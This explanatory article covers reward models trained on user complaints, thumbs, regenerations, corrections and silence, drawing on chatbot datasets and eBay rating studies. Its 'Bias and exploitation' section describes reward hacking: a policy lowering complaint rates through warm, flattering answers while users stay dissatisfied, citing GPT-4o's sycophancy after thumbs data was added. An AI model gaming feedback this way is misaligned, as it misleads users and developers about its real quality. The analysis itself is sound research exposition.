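# Learning reward models from complaints and silence

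## What changes when a reward model learns from complaints instead of ratings?

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good people would judge the response to be. AI companies use these numbers to train chatbots, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps: training a language model that can follow a user's questions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and optimising the language model against the reward model's scores. In the classic version, paid raters provide the preferences by picking the better of two responses. Companies now also train on what ordinary users do, such as pressing thumbs-down, asking for another try, correcting the chatbot, or giving up and leaving.

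Paid raters have to give feedback, but users can stay silent and usually do. Most of the difficulties with using complaints as training data come from this difference.

### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula that calculates hours worked from start and finish times. Of two answers, A and B, only A handles shifts that run past midnight. A paid rater sees both and picks A.

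The reward model gives each answer a score, $r_A$ and $r_B$. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater picks A. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, because only the difference counts. The training penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. Here it is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. An optimiser then adjusts the reward model's weights over many thousands of pairs to minimise the average penalty. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used 33,000 prompts for this step, by Lambert's count.

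Next comes the chatbot itself, which in this setting is called the policy: a rule for choosing responses. It writes responses to a fresh batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. The optimiser then makes the high-scoring responses more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely, which is also how OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's own procedure. Developers usually subtract a charge for drifting away from the model they started with, so that the policy maximises

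$$\text{average reward} - \beta \cdot \text{distance from the starting model}$$

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets how much drift costs. The choice of β matters a good deal. If A and B were the only possible answers and began equally likely, scores of 2 and 1 would lead to a policy that gives A 73% of the time at β = 1, and over 99% of the time at β = 0.2. A modest gap in score can become a near-certainty in behaviour. That is fine when the gap reflects quality, but the optimiser treats a gap that comes from a flaw in the reward model in exactly the same way.

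Paid comparisons also have flaws. Reasonable annotators disagree, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and some reward a confident tone when the answer is wrong. In *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of how Meta trains its social chat characters, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model before and after training it on annotators' choices. Training hardly moved its accuracy from 59% when the test used single annotators' picks, but raised it from about 67% to 71% on pairs where three annotators had agreed.

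Rater data is noisy, but it has two advantages that complaints lack. Every pair gets a label, and the same person judges both answers to the same prompt. A harsh rater is equally harsh on A and B, so the harshness cancels out of the difference $r_A - r_B$.

### The signals, and why developers want them

Five user actions count as complaints here: flagging a response as wrong or harmful through a menu, clicking thumbs-down, regenerating (asking for another attempt at the same prompt), correcting the response in a follow-up message such as "that breaks when the shift ends after midnight", and abandoning the conversation. Some of these are much clearer signs of a problem than others. OpenAI writes that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", whereas a user who leaves may have got what they came for. Lambert cautions against using measurements like a closed tab or a repeated question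 without asking how they will interact with the model's later training and deployment.

Users also give praise through thumbs-up and heart reactions, but they rarely put it in words. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found explicit approval in about 1% of follow-up messages. Sparse praise can still be useful. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a reward model trained to predict "love" reactions closely forecast their live rate across ten model updates (a correlation of 0.95), though the paper warns that on its own it would mainly reward a positive tone.

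User signals are attractive partly because they save money. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human comparison data at around $500,000, delivered over about six weeks, and expects buyers to throw out a good part of the early batches. Collecting ratings and comparisons inside the product avoids the vendor but interrupts users. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue for learning from logs of ordinary behaviour because this takes no extra effort from users.

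Feedback is most useful when it concerns responses from the model currently being trained (on-policy data). A paid dataset becomes outdated as the model changes, while a deployed product keeps producing new data. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, describes a loop that collects billions of tokens of interaction with the company's Composer model, turns user responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and ships it, all in about five hours. The paper also gives perhaps the best reason for training on real interactions, which is that developers can build a convincing simulation of a computer for a coding model to practise on but find it much harder to simulate the user.

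The data does carry information about quality. Peng and colleagues took WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had a language model sort users' follow-up messages by how satisfied they sounded. They then trained a reward model on the resulting 186,000 examples, without any paid comparisons. On the hard portion of one standard test, designed to detect reward models that are misled by style and length, their larger model scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On another standard test it trailed, scoring 86.0% against a best of 95.1%. However, they discarded follow-ups that showed no clear feedback, so they didn't have to interpret the absence of a complaint.

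A developer who keeps the cases where users stayed silent has to label them. The simplest approach, which Nie and colleagues used for their models of user signals, is to train a classifier to predict whether the signal will occur, with a label of 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. A low predicted probability of a thumbs-down then serves as a high reward. Every case where the user stayed silent is labeled 0, whatever the user thought. Meta kept paid comparisons as its main source of reward because the user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering.

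### What the log records

Return to the spreadsheet formula, now with a single answer on the screen and a real user reading it. Let *b* be the probability that the user is in fact dissatisfied with the answer, the bad-response probability. Let *t* be the reporting rate, the chance that a dissatisfied user complains. And let *q* be the false-complaint rate, the chance that a user complains about an answer that was good. The probability of a complaint, *m*, is then

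$$m = b \cdot t + (1 - b) \cdot q$$

Suppose 1,000 users see the answer, with *b* = 0.20, *t* = 0.10 and *q* = 0.01. Of the 200 dissatisfied users, 20 complain, as do 8 of the other 800. The log contains 28 complaints, so *m* is 2.8%, but it has no record that another 180 users were dissatisfied.

If *b* = 0.05 and *t* = 0.37, with *q* unchanged, only 50 users are dissatisfied, but they are much more likely to report it, and *m* is again 2.8%. The developer sees the same log in both cases, although the answer disappoints four times as many people in the first.

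Wang and colleagues use nearly the same structure for a positive signal, the copy button: a copy happens when the user likes the response and acts on it. They assume that nobody copies a response they dislike, so their formula has no counterpart to *q*. That seems a reasonable simplification for copying, but it is riskier for complaints, because people misclick, blame the chatbot for a question they worded badly, or object when it rightly refuses a request. Even if false complaints are negligible on average, they can do serious damage where they are concentrated. Peng and colleagues found complaints about correct refusals in their data and corrected about 572 such labels, a tiny fraction of the whole. When they trained a smaller version of their reward model without the correction, its accuracy on cases where refusing was the right choice fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

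### Four kinds of silence

The users who did nothing are the larger group, and their silence can mean at least four things:

1. The user is satisfied. The formula works and they get on with their day.
2. The user is indifferent. They were trying the chatbot out, and don't much care whether the hours add up.
3. The user has not noticed the error. Nobody on this month's timesheet worked past midnight, so the totals look right.
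4. The user has noticed, and a complaint isn't worth the trouble. They fix the formula themselves, or ask a colleague.

Only the fourth user counts as one of the 180 missing complaints under the equation. The third user hasn't noticed the fault and, because *b* stands for dissatisfaction, counts as satisfied, so even a perfect estimate of *b* would miss the fault. One could instead define *b* as the chance that the answer is objectively wrong, and unnoticed errors would then lower *t*. Either definition works if used consistently, but user behaviour alone cannot reveal a mistake that no user has noticed.

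Statisticians call data with this kind of gap "missing not at random", because whether an answer is missing depends on what it would have been. Suppose a hotel leaves comment cards on the breakfast tables. If spilled juice ruins a random tenth of the cards, the hotel has fewer opinions, but the rest are still a fair sample. If business travellers tend to skip breakfast, however they slept, the hotel can correct for that because it knows which guests were on business. But if the guests who slept worst check out before breakfast, the hotel loses their cards because of what they would have said, and it can't tell from the remaining cards how large the loss is.

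If a complaint is a label reading "bad" and silence is a missing label, then the label is missing with probability 1 − *t* when the user is dissatisfied and 1 − *q* when they aren't. These probabilities are equal only if *t* = *q*, in which case good and bad answers draw complaints equally often and a complaint carries no information. So whenever complaints are informative, the silent cases are unrepresentative.

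### Bias and exploitation

Training on such data raises two questions. Is the learned reward biased, meaning that it ranks responses differently than users would if they all gave their honest opinion? And can it be exploited?

Complaint data can be biased even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose people complain readily about a curt answer (*t* = 0.30) but feel awkward about marking down a warm, apologetic one (*t* = 0.05). If the curt answer disappoints 20% of its readers and the warm one 40%, with *q* at 0.01 for both, the curt answer draws complaints 6.8% of the time and the warm one 2.6%. A reward model that predicts complaints perfectly will prefer the warm answer, even though it disappoints readers twice as often. More data of the same kind won't help, because the model has already learned *m* exactly and *m* is the wrong target.

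A policy trained against that score can lower *m* by lowering *b*, which is the intended result, or by lowering *t*, which leaves users just as unhappy but less likely to complain. Training will favour whichever is easier to find. Lowering *t* is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Companies have reason to take this seriously, since OpenAI's GPT-4o model became noticeably more flattering in April 2025 after an update that, among other changes, added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to its rewards. Users can also manipulate the score by complaining about good answers they want to see less often.

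Jackson and colleagues agree that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model trains on live users, but they think it is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real people trying to finish their work are less forgiving, so each attempted hack becomes something like a bug report. That is plausible for a coding tool, because users tend to come back when the code is broken. It is less reassuring for the warm, apologetic answer, because most readers who are disappointed by it don't complain.

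## What do thumbs-down, regenerations, corrections and abandonment each measure?

The reporting rate *t* and the false-complaint rate *q* depend on which kind of complaint one counts. A user whose spreadsheet formula breaks may type "that fails after midnight" without thinking to press thumbs-down. If the formula works, the user will probably just close the tab. The signals also differ in what the user gets out of them, which explains a good deal about how common they are.

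### Thumbs-down

A thumbs-down takes one click (a flag takes a few more), but it usually doesn't improve the answer on the screen, so few people bother. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant built into the patient records system of an academic medical center. Staff could press thumbs-up or thumbs-down under each answer, and between September 2025 and April 2026 they did so in 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. In the test data, 168 of 427 ratings were thumbs-down. If that share held throughout, about 0.6% of interactions received a thumbs-down.

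The share of negative ratings is easy to over-interpret. In *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026), participants building a large demonstration network rated 389 responses from a support chatbot, 124 of them negatively. The paper uses the other 68% as a baseline for how useful such chatbots are, but that baseline is valid only if any unrated answers were about as good as the rated ones.

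A thumbs-down also depends on who gives it. In the medical center's cardiology department, physicians rejected 9 of the 10 answers they rated and nurse practitioners 1 of 40, though both groups often wanted summaries of a patient's history. Physicians who gave reasons complained of false information and missing details, such as a patient's pacemaker. Unell and colleagues suggest that physicians need more specific answers, whereas a general summary may be enough for a nurse practitioner. If so, the physicians' complaints would be poor evidence of what other staff want. But the nurse practitioners may also have received equally faulty summaries without noticing, and we can't determine from the ratings which explanation is right.

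Errors that users don't notice are the main thing this signal misses. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) compared how participants and experts judged chatbot answers to questions about abuse carried out through phones and other technology. Participants' ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and answers in which experts found faults.

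### Regenerations

A regeneration shows that the user wanted another answer, which doesn't necessarily mean that the first was bad. Regenerating takes only a click and a short wait, so users may do it because they are dissatisfied, are curious how much the answers vary, or want several slogans to choose from.

Rates for the regenerate button are hard to find. WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, holds prompts, responses, timestamps and scrambled IP addresses, so researchers look instead for people who submit nearly the same prompt again. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) did this for the 275,635 story requests it found in WildChat, grouping those whose opening text overlapped heavily. About three-quarters had at least one near-duplicate, and the other 68,271 matched no other request. Most of the repetition comes from heavy users,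 since the paper estimates that only about 2,600 people wrote the grouped requests.

The researchers then arranged each group as a tree, attaching every prompt to the most similar earlier one. The tree shows whether a user kept revising the latest version or went back to an older one. Changes to the plot were the most common edit. Other users swapped a character, for example replacing a video-game fighter with Thor and keeping the rest of the contest the same. A swap like that is unlikely to be a complaint about the first story. Some of the rewordings may well have been attempts to fix a bad story, but nobody asked the users why they made them.

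A developer with a product's own logs can separate the motives for retrying somewhat better. A retry on a payroll calculation, which has one right answer, is much stronger evidence of dissatisfaction than a retry on a limerick, and a user who returns to the first version and copies it presumably liked it. The developer needs to look across conversations, because 94% of the story prompts that revised an earlier one were in a different conversation from the earlier prompt.

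Regeneration also misses bad answers when users doubt that another attempt will help. They rewrite the request, explain what went wrong, or leave instead.

### Corrections in the next message

Corrections take the most effort, but they can get the user a better answer. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) offer this as the reason negative feedback outnumbers positive by about 15 to 1 in conversations with chatbots, since thanking a chatbot isn't useful to the user. That ratio comes from 223 conversations that one of the researchers labeled by hand, using five categories of feedback. The conversations were drawn from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of a million conversations with various chatbots.

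- **Repeat or rephrase (37 cases).** The user makes the same request again, often in different words.
- **Make aware with correction (18).** The user points out the error and explains what to change, as in "No, I wanted...".
- **Make aware without correction (13).** The user only objects: "That's incorrect."
- **Ask for clarification (24).** The user asks for something the answer should have included.
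- **Positive feedback (9).** The user thanks or praises the chatbot.

These 101 cases came from 77 conversations, about a third of the sample. The sample included only conversations that continued after the first answer, which 334,319 of the million did. The researchers then used a language model to search all 334,319, and it labeled 115,312 as containing feedback, about one in nine of the original million. That count is rough because, on the hand-labeled conversations, 43% of the passages the model picked out were correct, and it found 58% of the real cases.

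An earlier scheme had another category, "ignore and continue", for users who pass over an error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues dropped it because one can't recognise it without first checking the answer for errors. Such a check exists for one older dataset, where 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot contained 48 errors and 11 instances of negative feedback, so at most 23% of the errors drew a complaint in words. That chatbot was far weaker than today's, so the figure may not apply to current ones, but few datasets have both counts.

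### Does training on corrections help?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on responses that users had praised, and GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original's 78% of the time. A model trained on randomly chosen conversations was preferred 75% of the time, so most of the gain came from training on chatbot conversations of any kind. Adding corrections as negative examples raised the 78% figure to 79%.

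Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested the idea more thoroughly on conversations from LMSYS, where many users came to compare chatbots, and WildChat, where people got free access for everyday tasks in return for sharing their logs. They labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Feedback appeared in 43 of 74 second messages in LMSYS and 30 of 34 in WildChat, and in nearly all messages from the fifth onward. These rates are high partly because rephrasings and requests for clarification count as feedback. The LMSYS conversations were also ones in which the 2024 study had already found feedback, and the WildChat sample, though random, was small.

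For larger samples, GPT-4o-mini labeled the feedback, with worked examples in its instructions. On complete conversations, 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were actually feedback, and it found only 36% of the messages human annotators had marked.

Next they collected prompts whose answers had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write new answers. It worked either from the original prompt alone or with the old answer and the user's complaint in view. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate 20,000 of these answers, and used new answers to random prompts as a control. The tests were MT-Bench, with 80 questions averaging about 90 tokens (word fragments), and WildBench, with harder requests averaging about 500. GPT-4 graded both. The results for WildChat data were:

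| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped on short questions but hurt on long, complex ones, where Vicuna ended up worse than before training. The pattern was the same with LMSYS data, except that Mistral didn't benefit on short questions either. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because long requests already spell out what the user wants, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows such instructions less closely.

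They also tried a cruder method, closer to training on thumbs. It makes praised responses more likely and criticised ones less likely, without using what the user wrote. Vicuna barely changed on MT-Bench and got worse on WildBench. Mistral improved, but much less than when trained to imitate better answers.

The paper calls this feedback noisy, and one reason is the user's own prompt. In one example, the chatbot makes the plot a user asked for, and the user then writes "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" In LMSYS, prompts that led to complaints scored 0.23 on average for qualities such as specificity and complexity, against 0.31 for random prompts, although WildChat showed no such gap. Praise was even less reliable. The LMSYS prompts that led to praise scored lowest, at 0.18, and many were jailbreak attempts in which the user encouraged the chatbot to break its safety rules. Refusals explain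 little of the negative feedback, since they made up under 3% of responses and were about as common before a complaint as elsewhere.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that corrections are useful and that automated judges fail to recognize this. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to revise them. Qwen3-8B, a small model, fixed 49% of the errors with no feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was, and 81% when told how to fix it. This suggests roughly how much less a bare thumbs-down helps than a correction, at least for revising an answer. In cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the error, an AI judge preferred that revision 81% of the time when the small model had written both revisions, but only 55% when a stronger model had.

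This is a good objection to one of Liu and colleagues' results, in which an automated scorer didn't favour answers written with the complaint in view. It works less well against the training results, because GPT-4 graded both benchmarks and did reward the use of complaints on the short one. Still, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a judge does worse on problems it could not have fixed on its own, and WildBench probably has more of those. Grading by people with the relevant expertise could settle this, but would be slow and expensive.

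The same paper's more important finding for reward models is that a language model judged 47.9% of the negative feedback applicable to everyone asking the same question. (A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the verdicts checked.) The rest resembled a complaint from a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then explains that it should be vegan. That user really is dissatisfied, so the complaint isn't false in the sense of *q*, but a reward model shouldn't learn from it to mark down every pasta recipe containing cheese.

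### Refinement or follow-up?

Many users reply without openly correcting the response. After getting a formula for one timesheet, a user might write "now do the whole month". In *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics*, a public technical disclosure, Chugh, Mone and colleagues (2025) propose sorting such messages into two classes. A refinement tries to fix a failure in the response and counts as negative. A follow-up shows that the response met the user's goal and counts as positive. A language model sorts the messages, and reinforcement learning then makes responses that lead to refinements less likely.

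Follow-up messages are attractive because almost every continued conversation yields a label, but researchers disagree about what those labels should be. Liu and colleagues treat follow-ups as no feedback. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) counts moving on to the next stage as positive, yet it tells the model that reads the messages to "lean towards negative" when a reply sounds neutral. "Make it about a cat", after a story about a dog, could plausibly be labeled positive, negative or no feedback. People struggle with such judgments too. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on a large study of ChatGPT conversations, reports that human annotators rating interaction quality reached a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

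### Abandonment

Abandonment is hard to interpret because leaving takes no effort and every user eventually does it. Search researchers faced this problem long before chatbots, because a searcher who leaves without clicking on any result may have found nothing useful or may have read the answer on the results page. They call the second case good abandonment. *Why Don't You Click* (2021) cites log research in which good abandonment made up a large part of all abandonment, especially on phones. *The Anatomy of Relevance* (2015) notes that many of these searchers intended from the start to read the answer on the results page.

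For *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026), trained judges reviewed search sessions, including video recordings of them. They considered 53.2% of 1,895 abandoned searches successful and 6.5% of 5,009 searches with a click unsuccessful. The sample intentionally overrepresented difficult sessions, so these aren't rates for search in general, but they show how inaccurate it can be to treat abandonment as failure.

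Hwang and colleagues combine several behaviours to tell the two kinds apart. A search is more likely to have succeeded if the person spends some time on the page, doesn't scroll straight down or scan deeply, and doesn't then reword the search. Time on the page means little alone, because a person may be reading the answer or looking for it. Their model reached a balanced accuracy of 68% on abandoned searches (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing gets 50%), compared with 45% for an earlier rule. *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements* (2021) separated the two using cursor movements in a small user study. What the searcher does next helps only up to a point, because people stop searching both when they are satisfied and when they reach their frustration limit (*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*,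 2023). Even the Microsoft labels are judges' inferences, since nobody asked the searchers whether they were satisfied.

Abandonment is even harder to interpret with chatbots, because the answer normally appears in the conversation itself and users usually leave silently once they have it. Two-thirds of the LMSYS conversations stopped after one exchange, and counting them all as failures would be a mistake. Treating continued conversation as success doesn't work either. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) reports that training a chatbot to favour messages that users had replied to led to more controversial messages than any other signal tested, possibly because provocation gets replies.

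A user who leaves for good also stops producing labels. *Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018) models this with a platform that repeatedly chooses how hard to push a user, for instance how many emails to send each week. Each user has a hidden threshold θ. If the platform's choice *x* exceeds θ, the user leaves permanently. Otherwise the platform earns a reward *r(x)* and chooses again. The platform knows *F(x)*, the share of users whose threshold is below *x*, for every *x*, but doesn't know any individual user's threshold.

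One might expect the platform to start low and increase gradually until the user shows signs of leaving. If the threshold is fixed, that gains nothing, and the best policy is to choose the same *x* every time, the one that maximises

$$r(x)\,(1 - F(x))$$

To see why, suppose the platform plans three emails this week and five next week. Users who can't tolerate three leave under any plan that sends at least three. Increasing to five makes sense only if five is the best number for the users who remain, in which case the platform should have sent five from the start. If users' tolerance thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 10 emails a week and every email is worth the same, the best choice is five, and half the users leave in the first week.

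Experimenting on an individual user becomes worthwhile when a bad experience only sometimes drives them away. The best policy is then to try different actions until there is enough evidence to settle on one. Under this model, a chatbot's remaining users would be disproportionately tolerant, so later feedback may overstate the quality of the service. The model also assumes that the platform knows why someone left, which is reasonable for an unsubscribe button but not for a closed tab.

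### The signals side by side

The frequencies come from different products and aren't directly comparable.

| Signal | What triggers it | How common it is | Main false alarm | Main miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down or flag | Annoyance strong enough to be worth a click | Thumbs of either kind in 1.6% of interactions at Unell and colleagues' medical center, perhaps 0.6% thumbs-down | A sound answer that doesn't suit this user's role or taste | Errors the user doesn't notice, and annoyance not worth a click |
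| Regeneration | Wanting another answer | No rate for the button; three-quarters of WildChat story prompts had a near-duplicate | Curiosity, or wanting several versions | Users who expect the next attempt to be no better |
| Correction | Expecting that an explanation will get a better answer | About a third of LMSYS conversations that went past one exchange | A requirement the user left out of the prompt | Users who ignore the error, fix it themselves or leave |
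| Abandonment | Being finished, or giving up | Every conversation ends; two-thirds in LMSYS did so after one exchange | The answer was all the user needed | Dissatisfied users who stay and keep trying |

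## How much does silence say about satisfaction?

Most responses draw none of these signals, whichever ones a developer collects. A silent user is usually a little more likely to be satisfied than a user picked at random, because some dissatisfied users would have complained. The difference depends on the reporting rates, and in some settings silent users are less likely than average to be satisfied.

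### Bayes' rule for complaints and silence

Suppose that 20% of responses disappoint (*b* = 0.20), that 5% of dissatisfied users complain (*t* = 0.05), and that 0.5% of satisfied users complain (*q* = 0.005). Out of 10,000 responses, 2,000 disappoint the user and draw 100 complaints. The other 8,000 draw 40. A complaint therefore raises the chance that the user is dissatisfied from 20% to 100 in 140, or about 71%. Silence lowers it only to 19.3%, since 1,900 of the 9,860 users who don't complain are dissatisfied.

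Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general result:

$$P(\text{dissatisfied} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{b(1-t)}{b(1-t) + (1-b)(1-q)}$$

It is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of dissatisfied users for each satisfied one. Silence multiplies those odds by

$$\frac{1-t}{1-q}$$

In the example, the factor is 0.95/0.995, or about 0.955, so silence is almost no evidence of satisfaction. The factor gets close to zero only if nearly every dissatisfied user complains. Silence would lower the chance of dissatisfaction from 20% to 11% if *t* were 50%, and to 2.5% if *t* were 90%.

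One can see the problem without knowing *t* or *q*. At the academic medical center described earlier, staff rated only 1.6% of their interactions with the assistant, and removing so few cases can't change the make-up of the rest by much. Suppose that 20% of the assistant's answers were bad. If every rating had been a thumbs-down on a bad answer, 18.7% of the unrated answers would still have been bad. If every rating had been a thumbs-up on a good answer, the figure would have been 20.3%.

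The factor can also exceed 1, which makes silence evidence of dissatisfaction. If a product collects only complaints, this would require satisfied users to complain more often than dissatisfied ones. But many products also collect praise. If silence means no feedback of either kind, *t* and *q* become the chances that a dissatisfied and a satisfied person, respectively, give any feedback. When satisfied people give feedback more often, dissatisfied people are overrepresented among the silent.

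### Silent buyers on eBay

Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, studied 51,062 eBay rare-coin auctions from 2002 that ended in a sale. Buyer and seller could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative, or leave no rating. Buyers rated 68% of the sales, and 99% of their ratings were positive. These ratings seem to overstate buyers' satisfaction, given that online auctions produced 16% of the consumer fraud complaints that the US Federal Trade Commission received in 2004. Dellarocas and Wood estimate that 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, 20.4% mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% very dissatisfied.

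They had to make assumptions to get these figures. They prove that no amount of data can determine how many traders were satisfied if traders may post any rating after any outcome. So they assume that each level of satisfaction has one matching rating (positive for satisfied, neutral for mildly dissatisfied, negative for very dissatisfied), and that traders either post that rating or stay silent.

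They can then use the fact that two people can report on every sale. Each side does one of four things, which makes 16 combinations, and the frequencies of these combinations provide 15 independent equations. These are enough to solve for the 14 unknowns. Eight of the unknowns describe how often each pair of outcomes occurs, and the other six are reporting rates, one for each level of satisfaction on each side.

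Part of the information comes from how often buyer and seller are both silent. Buyers stayed silent in 26% of the sales that the seller had rated and in 52% of those the seller hadn't. If the two sides' silences were unrelated, about 7% of sales would have had no rating from either side, but the actual share was 12%. The simplest version of the model assumes that, for a given pair of outcomes, one side's decision to report doesn't affect the other's. Under that assumption, the extra unrated sales must come from sales that disappointed people who rarely report disappointment.

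In this version, 82% of satisfied buyers posted a rating, compared with 1.7% of the mildly dissatisfied and 41% of the very dissatisfied. The last figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 22% to 77%). An estimated 18.5% of all buyers were dissatisfied. By Bayes' rule, about 55% of silent buyers were dissatisfied, so the odds of dissatisfaction were more than five times as high among silent buyers as among buyers overall. Nearly all of this increase comes from the mildly dissatisfied, since very dissatisfied buyers were few and often posted a rating.

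Silences may also come in pairs because being rated prompts people to rate in return. Dellarocas and Wood therefore built a second version that uses when each rating arrived. After a positive rating from the seller, satisfied buyers posted at about 3.3 times their earlier rate, while mildly dissatisfied buyers posted at about a third of theirs. Very dissatisfied buyers also became more likely to post, perhaps because the seller had already rated them and could no longer retaliate. The 78.9% estimate comes from this version and is close to the simpler version's 81.5%, so reciprocity doesn't seem to account for the hidden dissatisfaction.

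Something else about a sale, such as a coin's low price, might make both sides less inclined to rate it. The model would then tend to count some contented traders as mildly dissatisfied. Dellarocas and Wood found no significant link between price and how often satisfied buyers left ratings, which counts against price as the explanation. But nobody asked the silent buyers how they felt, so the 20.4% figure depends on the model being roughly right.

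A chatbot doesn't rate its users, so a developer has no second report to compare with the first.

### Counting silence against the seller

The method stopped working on eBay too in 2008, when the company barred sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, used a simpler measure that needs ratings only from buyers. eBay displayed each seller's "percent positive", the share of ratings that were positive. Their measure, "effective percent positive", divides the number of positive ratings by the number of sales, including those that nobody rated.

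Suppose two sellers each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, so both are 99% positive. If the first made 120 sales and the second 150, their effective scores are 82.5% and 66%. The scores differ only because 20 of the first seller's buyers left no rating, compared with 50 of the second's. Across the sellers in the data, the ordinary score had a median of 100%, which made it nearly useless for telling them apart, while the effective score had a median of 67% and varied widely.

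Silence probably included many bad experiences. In October 2011, eBay buyers left negative feedback on 0.39% of more than 44 million US transactions but opened a formal dispute over more than 1%, even though a dispute takes more effort. Buyers were also less likely to have a recorded bad experience (negative feedback, a dispute or a low score on eBay's more detailed ratings) with sellers whose effective score was high.

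Nosko and Tadelis then tested the measure in a field experiment. For about three weeks from mid-December 2011, eBay moved sellers with high effective scores up the search results for a random 10% of US traffic. The comparison covers only users whom eBay could link to a single browser, so that nobody in it saw both rankings. There were about 1.3 million users in the treatment group and about 11.5 million in the control group.

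The new ranking didn't reduce purchases during the experiment. Of the treated users, 61.9% bought again within 180 days, compared with 61.6% of the control group. After adjustment for past purchases and searches, the difference shrank from 0.3 percentage points to 0.1 but remained statistically significant. Adjustment shouldn't matter so much in a randomised experiment, and Nosko and Tadelis suggest that small chance differences between the groups may be responsible. The lower figure seems safer to rely on.

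Either effect is small, but the intervention was also small, raising the average effective score of the sellers people bought from only from 61.6% to 62.3%. Without adjustment, the return rate rose by about 0.25 points among the quarter of users with the fewest past purchases and hardly at all among the most experienced quarter. This fits the idea that newcomers were still making up their minds about eBay. Because sellers' ordinary scores were nearly identical, the experiment is fairly direct evidence that silence contained information about quality that the posted ratings lacked.

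The measure worked partly because sellers didn't know about it. Nosko and Tadelis advise platforms to use it in search rankings without displaying it, because sellers who saw it would probably start harassing buyers who left no feedback. Silence would then depend on how hard the seller had pushed for a rating.

### Can biased ratings still be informative?

In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) are more optimistic about biased ratings. They accept that eBay buyers are reluctant to report bad experiences, and ask how many sales it takes to tell a good seller from a poor one despite this.

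In their model, a buyer is more likely to leave a rating if the purchase changed their opinion of the seller. They surveyed 1,000 US online shoppers, who put the chance of a good experience at 88% with a high-quality seller and 49% with a lower-quality one, and thought 69% of new sellers were high-quality. The researchers chose the remaining values to match eBay data, which gave a baseline chance of leaving a rating of 74% after a good experience and 7% after a bad one. In simulations with these values, the record after 25 sales, including about 17 ratings, was enough to classify 95% of sellers correctly, compared with 69% if every seller were classified as high-quality.

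The simulation assumes that buyers know how biased the ratings are and can see which sales went unrated. eBay's buyers couldn't see that, but a platform or chatbot developer can. Under these assumptions, bias slows learning but doesn't prevent it. When people in the simulation were as willing to report bad experiences as good ones, learning was nearly as fast as if every sale had been rated.

The same reasoning applies to weak evidence from chatbot users. Suppose an answer is either bad for everyone or fine for everyone, with a 20% chance of being bad, and the complaint rates are those from the start of this section. If 50 users see the answer and none complains, the chance that it is bad falls to 2.4%. But that result depends on using the right value of *t*. If the answer is so warm and apologetic that only 1% of disappointed readers complain, the chance falls only to about 16%. Also, a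 chatbot usually writes a new answer for each user, so the developer has to pool similar answers and hope that people complain about them at similar rates.

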